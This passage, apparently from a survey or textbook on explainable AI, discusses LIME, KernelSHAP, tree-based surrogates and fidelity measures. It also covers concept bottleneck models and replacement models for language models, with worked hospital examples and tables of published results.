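As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach 0.5 and 0.3, the drops from switching off one feature of the actual patient. The surrogate describes the patient better and the distant case worse. (Equal weights happen to reproduce the Shapley values here, but in general they don't when there are three or more features.)

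With real data, shrinking the neighbourhood only helps up to a point. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe both extremes for LIME on tables of numbers. If the width is very large, LIME fits a simple model to the whole of $f$. If it is very small, the only samples with non-negligible weight have every feature on, so the fit is a constant and gives no information about any feature. They prove that when $f$ is linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the true slopes of $f$, but they also show that changing a setting alone can remove an important feature from the explanation.

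LIME's default settings for tables tend to produce a large neighbourhood. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) report in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that the software samples from the whole range of the data, wherever the case lies, and relies on the weights alone for locality. They tested it on a random forest that separates two interlocking crescents of points. LIME drew boundaries with similar slopes for three points in different places, although the forest's own boundary ran in a different direction near each of them, because features that matter everywhere had outweighed those that matter locally.

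An alternative to LIME's default sampling is to find the nearest input to which the black box gives the other label and sample around that input. On a credit data set, the surrogate's average agreement with the black box near the explained cases was 0.67 with default LIME, 0.70 with a narrower width and 0.85 with the new sampling, where 1 is perfect. The new sampling seems a good choice for a doctor who wants to know what would change a label. It's less clearly right for a patient with a score of 0.99, because the nearest boundary may be far away.

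### What "off" means

An analyst can't delete a patient's age the way she deletes a word from a text, because every patient has an age. LIME instead cuts each numerical feature into bins, four by default. A feature is "on" when the sample's value falls into the same bin as the patient's, and "off" otherwise.

LIME's coefficients can depend on how many bins each feature is divided into. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) applies LIME to a linear model with ten features. With four bins per feature the coefficients are clearly different from zero, but with five they are all close to zero, although the model and the case are the same.

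For example, suppose $f$ rises steadily with age, the hospital's patients are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and every sample has the same weight. With four bins, a patient of 52 falls into the bin from 50 to 65. The average age is 57.5 inside that bin and 47.5 outside it, so the average score is higher inside and age gets a positive coefficient. With five bins, she falls into the middle one, from 44 to 56. The average age is 50 both inside and outside, so the coefficient is zero. A patient of 49 would get a negative coefficient with four bins. A doctor who compared the two patients' four-bin explanations might think that age affects their scores in opposite directions.

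KernelSHAP defines "off" differently. In principle, the analyst averages $f$ over the likely values of the missing feature, given the features that are on. The usual shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee describe, treats the features as independent and replaces the missing value with values from other patients. As with TREPAN's made-up cases, this can produce combinations that no real patient has, and the explanation then depends partly on how $f$ behaves on inputs for which nobody uses it.

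For images, the colour used to cover patches can change the prediction. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, took a photograph that a neural network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and covered all but one of its 11 patches. When they filled each covered patch with its own average colour, as LIME does, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was still 77%, probably because the edges between patches left the dog's outline visible. When they used black, the network's top label was "Siberian husky", at 59%.

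The same photograph shows that adding up the effects of separate patches can give the wrong answer. LIME gave the remaining patch a coefficient of 0.4 and its neighbour 0.3. Uncovering the neighbour as well should have raised the probability by about 30 percentage points, but it rose by four, from 77% to 81%.

### Different runs, different answers

LIME picks its samples at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and compared the 20 most important patches from each run. At the default width, even with more than 2,000 samples, the average overlap between runs (the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either) was about 0.4, or about 11 shared patches out of 20.

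They attribute the near-zero coefficients to the sample weights. In a picture with 20 patches, a random sample typically has ten switched off, and their formula gives it a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a sample with a single patch off has a weight of only $10^{-7}$. With weights this small, the samples have almost no effect on the fit, so the small penalty on large coefficients that the software adds for stability dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

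However, this calculation uses the straight-line distance between on/off rows. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the image software's default is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the rows. Under their formula, a sample with ten of 20 patches off has a weight of about 0.5, half that of the original picture, whereas the straight-line distance gives nearly every sample almost no weight. The overlap of 0.4 may therefore not apply to people who use the default distance.

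Tan, Tian and Li propose sampling close to the case, so that the samples need no weights. One version of their method rarely switches patches off, and another adds random noise to the picture. Both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. The first result deserves caution, because by the paper's own formula a given patch is off in only about one sample in nine million at the default width. A few hundred samples would be copies of the original picture, and a fit to identical copies is stable but uninformative. The version with noise does not have this problem.

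Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, though the number their proof requires rises steeply with more patches or a smaller width. An analyst can therefore run LIME several times and see whether the answers agree. If they do, random sampling has little effect on the coefficients, but they still depend on the width, the bins and the replacement colour.

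### Trees instead of lines

The linear surrogate in the four-query example failed because the drug and blood pressure reinforce each other. A small tree can represent this interaction by splitting first on the drug and then on blood pressure. Its four leaves have the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, exactly matching $f$. The doctor can see from the tree that without the drug the patient would score 0.4 and, at a threshold of 0.5, get a negative label.

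Sokol and Flach built LIMEtree on this idea. It follows LIME until the fitting step, where it fits a single regression tree whose leaves hold the probabilities of several classes. LIME needs a separate linear model for each class, and the user has to work out how they relate. With one tree, the user can ask what would change the prediction from Eskimo dog to husky, or what would happen if a particular patch were covered, and get consistent answers.

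Under certain conditions, the tree matches the black box perfectly on the on/off samples, but this can require a large tree. A tree that gives each combination its own leaf needs four leaves for two features and 2,048 for the 11 patches of the dog photograph. A shallower tree is readable but has to put different combinations in the same leaf.

A hard yes-or-no question also makes the surrogate's output jump at the split. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary tree to the weighted samples, convert it into an equivalent small neural network, replace each hard split with a smooth curve and adjust the whole network to match $f$ more closely. They tested this method on eight data sets, with a neural network as the black box. Four of the results are below. Fidelity is $R^2$ on samples around each case, and stability is the similarity between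 explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means identical up to scale.

| Data set | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
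| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight data sets, all except Ames housing. On California housing, most of the gain came from using any kind of tree instead of a linear model. The linear scores are also low in absolute terms, since a surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.3 misses most of the black box's local behaviour. The linear surrogate's explanations were still almost identical from run to run, so stability is not evidence of fidelity.

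Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the neural tree's lower stability could help, because varied explanations are more likely to include the best one. This seems unconvincing for a doctor who sees only one of them. The surrogate also may not behave much like a decision tree. At the softness they used, a patient who exceeds a threshold by 0.5 gets a value of 0.46 where a hard split would give 1, so many patients go partly down both branches, and the path the doctor reads only approximates the surrogate.

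### When a local explanation is informative

Even a perfectly faithful local explanation may tell its reader very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this precise. Take everything the reader already knows about $f$ and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that fit this knowledge. She then learns the prediction $f(x_0)$ for one case, which rules out some of them, and then the explanation, which may rule out more:

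$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : g \text{ has the same explanation at } x_0\}$$

They call the explanation informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is less complex than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, so ruling out a few functions is not enough. They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

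An explanation might give the slope of $f$ at one patient, which is roughly what LIME estimates with a narrow width. If the reader knows that $f$ is linear, the score and the slopes together determine $f$ completely. If she knows only that $f$ stays within a tiny distance of some linear function, it might have ripples too small to matter for any decision but steep enough to give it any slope at a given point. The slope then reflects the ripple, and the explanation is uninformative. The same holds if she knows only that $f$ is smooth enough to have slopes. Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative if she knows that the tree is shallow.

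Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex functions one point at a time is bound to fail. They doubt that such explanations would satisfy the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Developers could fix this problem by also disclosing that $f$ is simple or changes slowly, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

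The proofs look sound as an account of what a reader can infer about the rest of $f$, but their definition of "informative" is demanding. Suppose the doctor learns that this patient's score would be 0.4 without the heart drug. That true fact may lead her to overrule the label, but it would probably not count as informative under the definition, because it gives the value of $f$ at only one more point. LIME also uses thousands of queries spread over a neighbourhood, and its analyst can check how well the surrogate fits them, so the result about exact slopes does not apply to it directly. The doctor still can't assume that the drug has the same effect on the next patient's score, and would have to query $f$ for that patient too.

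## Fidelity: how well a surrogate matches the model

Suppose the analyst fits a decision tree to the labels that the hospital's black-box model $f$ gave to past patients. She then runs the tree and $f$ on the 1,000 patients in the confusion matrix. If the two give the same label to 930 patients, the tree's fidelity is 93%. She can calculate this without knowing any true diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many of the 930 shared labels are correct.

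### Measuring agreement

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, define fidelity both for a fixed set of $n$ cases and for a probability distribution $D$ from which cases come:

$$\text{Fid}(g, f) = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) = f(x_i)\}}{n} \qquad \text{Fid}_D(g, f) = P_{x \sim D}\big[g(x) = f(x)\big]$$

The analyst usually wants to know how likely the tree is to match $f$ on future patients, and she estimates this from the proportion of matches in her sample. The estimate holds only for patients like those in the sample. Suppose the tree matches 180 of $f$'s 230 positive labels and 750 of its 770 negative ones, a fidelity of 93%. On a ward where $f$ labels half the patients positive, the same rates of agreement would give a fidelity of 88%.

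A useless surrogate can also have high fidelity. One that labels everyone negative has a fidelity of 77% at this hospital, because $f$ labels 770 patients negative. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) also measure agreement separately on the black box's positive and negative labels. The useless surrogate then gets 0% on the positives and 100% on the negatives, and the analyst's tree gets 78% and 97%.

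For surrogates that return scores, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the black box's average score. A perfect match gives 1, and a surrogate that always returns the average gives 0. On the four combinations of heart drug and blood pressure in the previous section, counted equally, LIME's surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.94 and KernelSHAP's has 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, LIME's surrogate also gives all four labels correctly. KernelSHAP's gives only three, because it returns 0.5 for high blood pressure without the drug, where $f$ returns 0.4. A small difference in $R^2$ can thus hide a difference in labels. Some studies use the squared correlation instead, which is more lenient. A surrogate that always returned half of $f$'s score would get a perfect 1, yet it would label hardly anyone positive.

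*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes decision accuracy from explanation accuracy. Decision accuracy is whether the system's judgment is correct. Explanation accuracy is whether the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process. If $f$ labels a healthy patient positive because of her heart drug, the decision is wrong, but an explanation that names the drug is accurate, and it is the one her doctor needs. Fidelity is narrower because it compares only outputs. The report describes it as closely related to explanation accuracy and lists it as one of several tests of it. Other tests remove the features that rank highest in the explanation and measure how much the output changes.

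Even when a model is accurate and its explanation is faithful, the explanation can be false as an account of the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in accuracy or faithfulness can rule this out, because neither measures whether the explanation matches the mechanism that produces the outcomes. For example, a faithful surrogate of the pneumonia model described earlier would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but asthma does not protect against pneumonia.

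### Fidelity, simplicity and coverage

An analyst can increase fidelity by using a larger surrogate or by limiting it to a smaller region of the data. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of that region "coverage". In a toy example, a tree with seven leaves matched the black box on 92% of points spread over the whole range of the data. In a small enough region, a tree of the same size could do better, or a smaller tree could do as well.

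Poyiadzi and colleagues also trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose one case and drew circles of different sizes around it. For each circle, they fitted a linear surrogate to 2,000 random points inside. As the circle shrank, the surrogate's agreement with the network improved and then levelled off, but the coefficient of one feature went from positive to negative. Two analysts who chose different circles could therefore reach opposite conclusions about that feature's effect on the same case. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest showing the surrogate over a range of sizes. That seems sensible, although their experiments use mostly two-dimensional toy data, where a reader can see the circles.

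Fidelity can be uninformative when the region is very small. If $f$ labels every patient in the region positive, a surrogate that always predicts "positive" has perfect fidelity there, so the doctor needs to know the surrogate's coverage as well as its fidelity.

### Certifying fidelity with queries

If the analyst chooses a tree before querying $f$ on 1,000 new patients, she can use ordinary sampling theory to estimate the tree's fidelity. If the tree matches $f$ on 930 of them, the estimate is 93%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. She can't use the same method on the records used for fitting, because she chose the tree for how well it matched $f$ on those records.

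Ozaki and colleagues allow for that choice. They use the PAC (probably approximately correct) framework, which asks how many examples a learner needs before a good fit is unlikely to be luck. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate of disagreement the analyst will accept, $\delta$ the risk she will run that the guarantee fails, $|H|$ the number of trees she could have chosen and $k$ the number of mismatches she allows on the sample. Their bound on the number of queries $m$ is

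$$m \geq \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\epsilon^{1-k}}{\delta}\right) + k\right] + k$$

For trees with three questions about 22 yes-or-no features, $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, this comes to 277 queries. A tree with at most 10 mismatches on those queries should agree with the black box at least 80% of the time, with 90% confidence. The guaranteed 80% is much lower than the observed agreement, which would be at least 96%.

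One step of the published proof appears to be invalid, because it replaces $m$ with its smallest permitted value where doing so loosens the condition. The example still holds when checked directly. If a tree agrees with the black box less than 80% of the time, the chance that it makes 10 or fewer mismatches in 277 random queries is at most about one in $10^{15}$. Ozaki and colleagues count $3^{22}$ possible trees, about 31 billion, so the chance that any tree with less than 80% agreement passes this test is below 0.01%. This result holds for any black box. The paper assumes that the black box is itself one of the trees, but that assumption affects only whether the analyst can find a tree that passes.

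The team tried the method on four language models from the BERT family, which fill in blanks in sentences. Each sentence gave a birth period, a place and an occupation, and the model had to choose "he" or "she". The most common rule in the extracted trees was that a nurse is a "she". The stricter guarantees required larger trees, with at least 10 questions to stay within five mismatches and 18 to have none. The template allows only 360 sentences, so an analyst could query them all and know the fidelity exactly. The bound should be more useful for larger problems, since $m$ depends on the number of possible trees, not possible inputs.

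Dasgupta and Frost (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, provide sample-size bounds for local explanations. Such bounds concern an average over many cases, but a doctor looking for errors is interested in a small, unusual subset of those cases.

### Agreement on the errors

The tree and $f$ disagree on 70 of the 1,000 patients. There are only two labels, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let $e$ be the number of disagreements that fall on $f$'s 130 errors. On those $e$ patients the tree is right. On the other $70 - e$ it is wrong where $f$ was right. The tree's number of correct labels is therefore

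$$870 - (70 - e) + e = 800 + 2e$$

and it repeats $130 - e$ of $f$'s errors. Since $e$ can be anything from 0 to 70, the tree's accuracy lies between 80% and 94%, and it repeats between 60 and 130 of the errors. All these cases are compatible with a fidelity of 93%:

| Where the 70 disagreements fall | Tree's accuracy | False positives repeated (of 80) | False negatives repeated (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
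| All on $f$'s correct labels | 80% | 80 | 50 |
| Evenly over all patients | 82% | about 74 | about 47 |
| All on false positives | 94% | 10 | 50 |
| 50 on false negatives, 20 on correct labels | 90% | 80 | 0 |

Suppose again that $f$ labels almost everyone on a heart drug positive for no good reason, and that this causes 70 of the false positives. The tree in the third row would then be one that copies $f$ but leaves out the question about the drug. Its fidelity is 93%, yet a doctor who reads it will not see the flaw. It is also the most accurate of the four trees, so a hospital that picked its surrogate by accuracy would get the one that repeats the fewest of $f$'s errors.

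The same arithmetic works on published results for problems with two classes, provided they include both models' accuracies and the fidelity. Add the rate of disagreement to the surrogate's accuracy, subtract the black box's accuracy and halve the result. This gives the share of all cases on which the black box is wrong and the surrogate disagrees with it. Applied to Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN trees, it gives the last column here:

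| Data set | Fidelity overall | Network's error rate | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 15.5% | 90% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 7.8% | 83% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 92.4% | 5.9% | 58% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 85.7% | 9.4% | 40% |

In every case, the tree agreed with the network less often on the network's errors, and on the promoter data it repeated fewer than half of them. Perhaps the networks erred mostly on borderline cases, where a small tree follows them least well. The heart-disease and protein trees differ by less than two points in overall fidelity but by about 32 points on the errors, so overall fidelity is a poor guide to fidelity on the errors. An analyst needs true diagnoses to know which labels are errors, and if she has them for a sample, she should report agreement on the false positives and false negatives separately.

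### Whether an imperfect surrogate can be trusted

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If a surrogate were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Readers can't tell which cases it gets wrong, so she concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate than black boxes.

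By definition, an imperfect surrogate is wrong somewhere. A perfect one is possible, since a single tree can reproduce a whole random forest, but if people could read that tree they could use it in place of the forest, which is Rudin's point. Rudin's conclusion about trust seems less secure. The doctor has $f$'s label for her patient, so she can check whether the surrogate gives the same label and ignore the surrogate if it does not. The doctor's trust in $f$ can rest on its measured accuracy, which is 87% regardless of the quality of the explanation. But she can't tell from a matching label whether the surrogate reached it for the same reason as $f$.

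Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximation can be useful without reproducing the black box's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models they know are false. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. A doctor who can make such predictions has some grasp of how the model behaves, even if the explanation is only roughly right.

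*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar argument but adds the condition that users stay aware of where and how an explanation departs from the model. A fidelity of 93% doesn't meet this condition, because it shows how often the surrogate departs from $f$ but not where. The paper also argues that accepting an interpretable model is much like accepting a surrogate, because both are simplifications, the first of the world and the second of another model. But a doctor using an interpretable model can read the rule that produced the label even when the model is wrong about a patient, whereas a surrogate that is wrong about $f$ gives her a rule that was never applied.

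How much fidelity matters depends on what people want the surrogate for. An engineer can use it to find suspected errors and check each one by querying $f$, much as Bastani and colleagues confirmed the odd pattern in their diabetes forest. If one suspicion in ten is false, she loses a little time. A patient who asks why the hospital turned her away needs an explanation that is correct for her own case. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing and cites Bordt and colleagues, who found that post hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts.

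### Same outputs, different reasons

Rudin's main example of a surrogate that gives the wrong reasons concerns race. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data she worked with. A surrogate could therefore match such a model closely with a rule based on race, even if the model never uses race. She thinks ProPublica was misled in this way when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race.

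Suppose everyone over 70 at the hospital takes the heart drug and nobody younger does. A tree that asks about age and a tree that asks about the drug will have the same fidelity on real patients. To tell which is right, the analyst has to query $f$ on someone who breaks the pattern, such as a made-up 50-year-old who takes the drug. Agreement on such inputs is better evidence about the model's reasons, but fidelity measured on real patients leaves them out. Developers can also deliberately create a mismatch between the explanation and the model's reasons by building a model so that its explanations mislead, as Phillips and colleagues warn.

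Researchers can test whether an explanation method finds the right features by applying it to a model they can already read. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. Their model was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model, which identifies people who have had a heart attack using a US health survey of 442,067 respondents. They ran KernelSHAP and LIME on it as if it were a black box, and compared the resulting feature rankings with the model's own.

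They measured agreement by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 25 explanation samples, KernelSHAP reached 0.724, which means it put 86% of feature pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. With 500 samples, it reached 0.870, or 94% of pairs. LIME stayed near 0.626, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it had. About six of LIME's ten strongest features were among the true ten strongest, an overlap of 0.45 on the measure used earlier for repeated runs of LIME.

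More samples reduced KernelSHAP's error, which suggests that much of it was sampling noise. LIME's error did not shrink, so sampling noise does not explain it. Some of it may come from a difference in definition, because a LIME coefficient is not meant to equal a feature's average contribution in an additive model. Either way, LIME's top ten misleads a reader who takes it as the features the model relies on most. The test used rankings averaged over many people, so it doesn't show how often the explanation for one person is wrong.

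Researchers who want to know how a closed language model works often use an open one as a surrogate, because they can inspect its internals, and hope that the findings carry over. The open model is not fitted to the closed one's outputs, so it could match them poorly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

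In this study, prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds of answering yes, measured on 3,270 questions. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the changes in their log-odds when one sentence of the prompt is deleted at a time, so it is high when the same sentences matter to both models. The median over all pairs of models was 0.718 for prediction fidelity and 0.451 for attribution fidelity. Attribution fidelity fell to 0.168 when single words were deleted instead of sentences.

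On this evidence, models that agree on the answer often disagree on why. But the gap mostly disappears when the questions are split by their true answer:

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| True answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

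Any two competent models give higher log-odds to questions whose answer is yes, and this alone produces a high correlation over the whole set. Among questions with the same answer, the models agree about as little on the scores as on the sentences. The last two rows need more caution because they include only questions that both models got right, which narrows the range of scores and tends to lower their correlation. Attribution fidelity is low in all of the first three rows, at around 0.43 to 0.45. Measurement noise doesn't explain the low values, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or better.

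Attention weights, which record how strongly a model draws on each part of the text, were similar between open models, with a median agreement of 0.904. But one model's attention weights explained almost none of the variation in how much each deletion changed another model's answer (0.002).

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for questions on which an open model is a good guide to a closed one, using Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. They picked out the third of questions on which a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer. On these, Qwen's most influential passage sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. On the other two-thirds, the two models agreed 47% of the time. A user can measure the strength of this support from the open model alone, and so get some warning of where the surrogate's reasons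 are likely to differ from the closed model's. The size of Qwen's log-odds gave no such warning. Checking the surrogate also requires a closed model that reveals log-probabilities, so the study had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families.

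## Why explaining a model with a surrogate leaves its accuracy unchanged

A hospital can get a surrogate explanation of its model without giving up any of the model's accuracy. Zachary Lipton describes this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) as explaining a model "without sacrificing predictive performance". Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues likewise write in *Improving Explanations* (2026) that methods such as SHAP and LIME can explain a model "without impacting classification accuracy". Neither paper supports the claim with an experiment, but none is needed, because the claim follows from the definition of a surrogate. It holds only under some conditions, however, and several similar-sounding methods don't meet them.

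### The argument

Fitting a surrogate does not change the black-box model $f$, because the analyst only sends it inputs and records the outputs. The model $f$ still makes every prediction. Accuracy depends only on the predicted labels and the true diagnoses, so the invented hospital's model is still right about 870 of its 1,000 patients. Its sensitivity, precision and AUC do not change either. Testing this experimentally could only reveal a software mistake, such as accidentally overwriting $f$. Even a surrogate that agreed with $f$ on only half the patients would leave the accuracy at 87%, so unchanged accuracy is no evidence that an explanation is good.

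The argument assumes that $f$ does not learn from the queries. If the hospital's model updated itself on every record it received, thousands of made-up patient records could shift its predictions, and the analyst would have to query a frozen copy.

The claim that explaining a model leaves its accuracy unchanged also depends on the cases staying the same. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which lowers their debt ratio without making them any better at repaying. If a lender explains its model and applicants act on the explanation, the model may become less accurate on next year's applicants even though nobody has changed it.

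### When the surrogate makes the predictions

If the hospital replaces $f$ with the surrogate, the argument no longer applies. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN trees were between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks they imitated. In principle accuracy could also rise, since a surrogate with 93% fidelity to $f$ could have an accuracy anywhere from 80% to 94%.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn explanations into predictors. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, add the effects up and check how closely the sum matches the black box's output. They do this only to evaluate the explanations and don't suggest deploying the predictors.

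One explanation they test is the partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction $f$ would make if everybody had the same given value for one feature. They prove that if the features are independent, adding up these curves gives the best additive summary of $f$. The summary misses only the interactions between features. In the earlier example with a heart drug and high blood pressure, the interaction accounts for about 5% of the variance in $f$'s scores if the four combinations are equally common.

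Selbæk and Hammer observe that a hospital which fitted an additive model in the first place would give up the same information. But a hospital that keeps $f$ and explains it additively loses the interaction only from the explanation, while $f$ can still use it to predict. (Whether that improves accuracy depends on whether the interaction is real or noise. The proof also needs independent features, and a heart drug and high blood pressure would hardly be independent in practice.)

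### Wrapper boxes

Some methods keep most of a black box but use an interpretable model for the final prediction. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) keeps a trained language model's internal representation of a text but uses a simple model to turn it into a label. One version takes a vote among the labels of the most similar training texts, while others use a decision tree or a small number of clusters. Users can then see the training examples that produced the label. The simple model is not designed to imitate the original, so the two can disagree.

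The researchers tried this with three language models on two tasks. In recognising toxic statements, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in either direction. In judging how one sentence relates logically to another, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.2.

These small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in the errors. For a decision tree attached to the language model BART-large, the published percentages fit a test set of 940 statements, of which 284 are toxic, and the following counts:

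| | Correct labels | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 760 | 95 | 85 |
| Decision tree on BART-large's representation | 763 | 64 | 113 |

Accuracy rose slightly, from 80.9% to 81.2%, but the tree missed 28 more toxic statements. At least 59 statements got a different label. The effect resembles raising the threshold, and a moderator who cares mostly about missed toxic statements would consider the change a loss. A true surrogate can't cause such a shift because it doesn't change any label.

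### Post hoc concept bottleneck models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, do something similar with images. They measure how strongly a trained network's internal representation of a picture expresses each of a set of human concepts, such as stripes or, for a skin lesion, a blue-whitish veil. Learning a concept takes about 50 pairs of pictures with and without it. A linear model then predicts the class from the concept scores alone. The converted model makes its own predictions, so it is not a post hoc explanation of the original network, despite the name.

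The paper promises to convert any network "without sacrificing model performance", which is close to Lipton's wording. Here are the results, where higher is better and 1 is perfect:

| Data set | Measure | Original | Concept bottleneck | Bottleneck with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
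| COCO-Stuff (scenes) | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (birds) | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The plain bottleneck did worse than the original on all six data sets. On CIFAR-100 it lost 18 percentage points, probably because the available concepts were not enough to distinguish 100 kinds of object. The promise therefore depends on the version in the last column, which adds a second linear model that uses the network's whole representation to correct the bottleneck's mistakes.

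The bypass recovers most of the loss, but its corrections do not go through the concepts, so the concept weights show only part of what determines the label. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the bypass as preserving performance but reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck. The gain may also be small elsewhere, since *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested a bypass on several other data sets and found only a minor improvement over the plain version.

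Even when a model stays accurate, its concepts may not mean what their names suggest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) replaced the concepts with random directions in the network's representation. On CIFAR-100, real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. Each random direction gives a score that is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. With enough different sums, the last step can recover those numbers, much as three different equations can determine three unknowns.

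In another test, the researchers used pictures of shapes with known colours and textures. The bottleneck learned its concepts from pictures that looked quite different, yet the converted model classified every shape correctly. When the researchers replaced the model's last step with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. The last step had evidently learned to compensate for wrong concept scores.

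### Models that developers change to make them easier to explain

Developers can also change $f$ itself to make its explanations simpler. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* lists one such case among its post hoc methods. McAuley and Leskovec trained a recommender system together with a model of the topics in people's reviews, so that readable topics would correspond to the hidden factors behind its ratings. The joint training affects the ratings, so accuracy could rise or fall, and the argument that explaining a model leaves its accuracy unchanged does not apply.

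Rossberg and colleagues measured the effect of choosing features that people understand. They asked 54 people to rate features from two data sets, one about phone customers who might switch provider and one about physical signs of smoking. They then compared models trained on the five most informative features with models trained on the five that people understood best among the ten most informative.

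On the phone data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) fell by 1.5 percentage points for a decision tree and rose by 0.2 for a random forest. On the smoking data, it fell by 0.5 points for the tree and 0.2 for the forest. These changes are small, and some may be due to chance, since the team used a single split into training and test cases. But the models in both groups had only five features, so the comparison does not measure how that limit itself affected accuracy.

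### Replacement models for language models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built a much larger kind of surrogate in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and most of its layers contain a block of artificial neurons whose activity is hard to interpret. The researchers trained a substitute for these blocks, made up of features that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They call the language model with the substitute in place a "replacement model".

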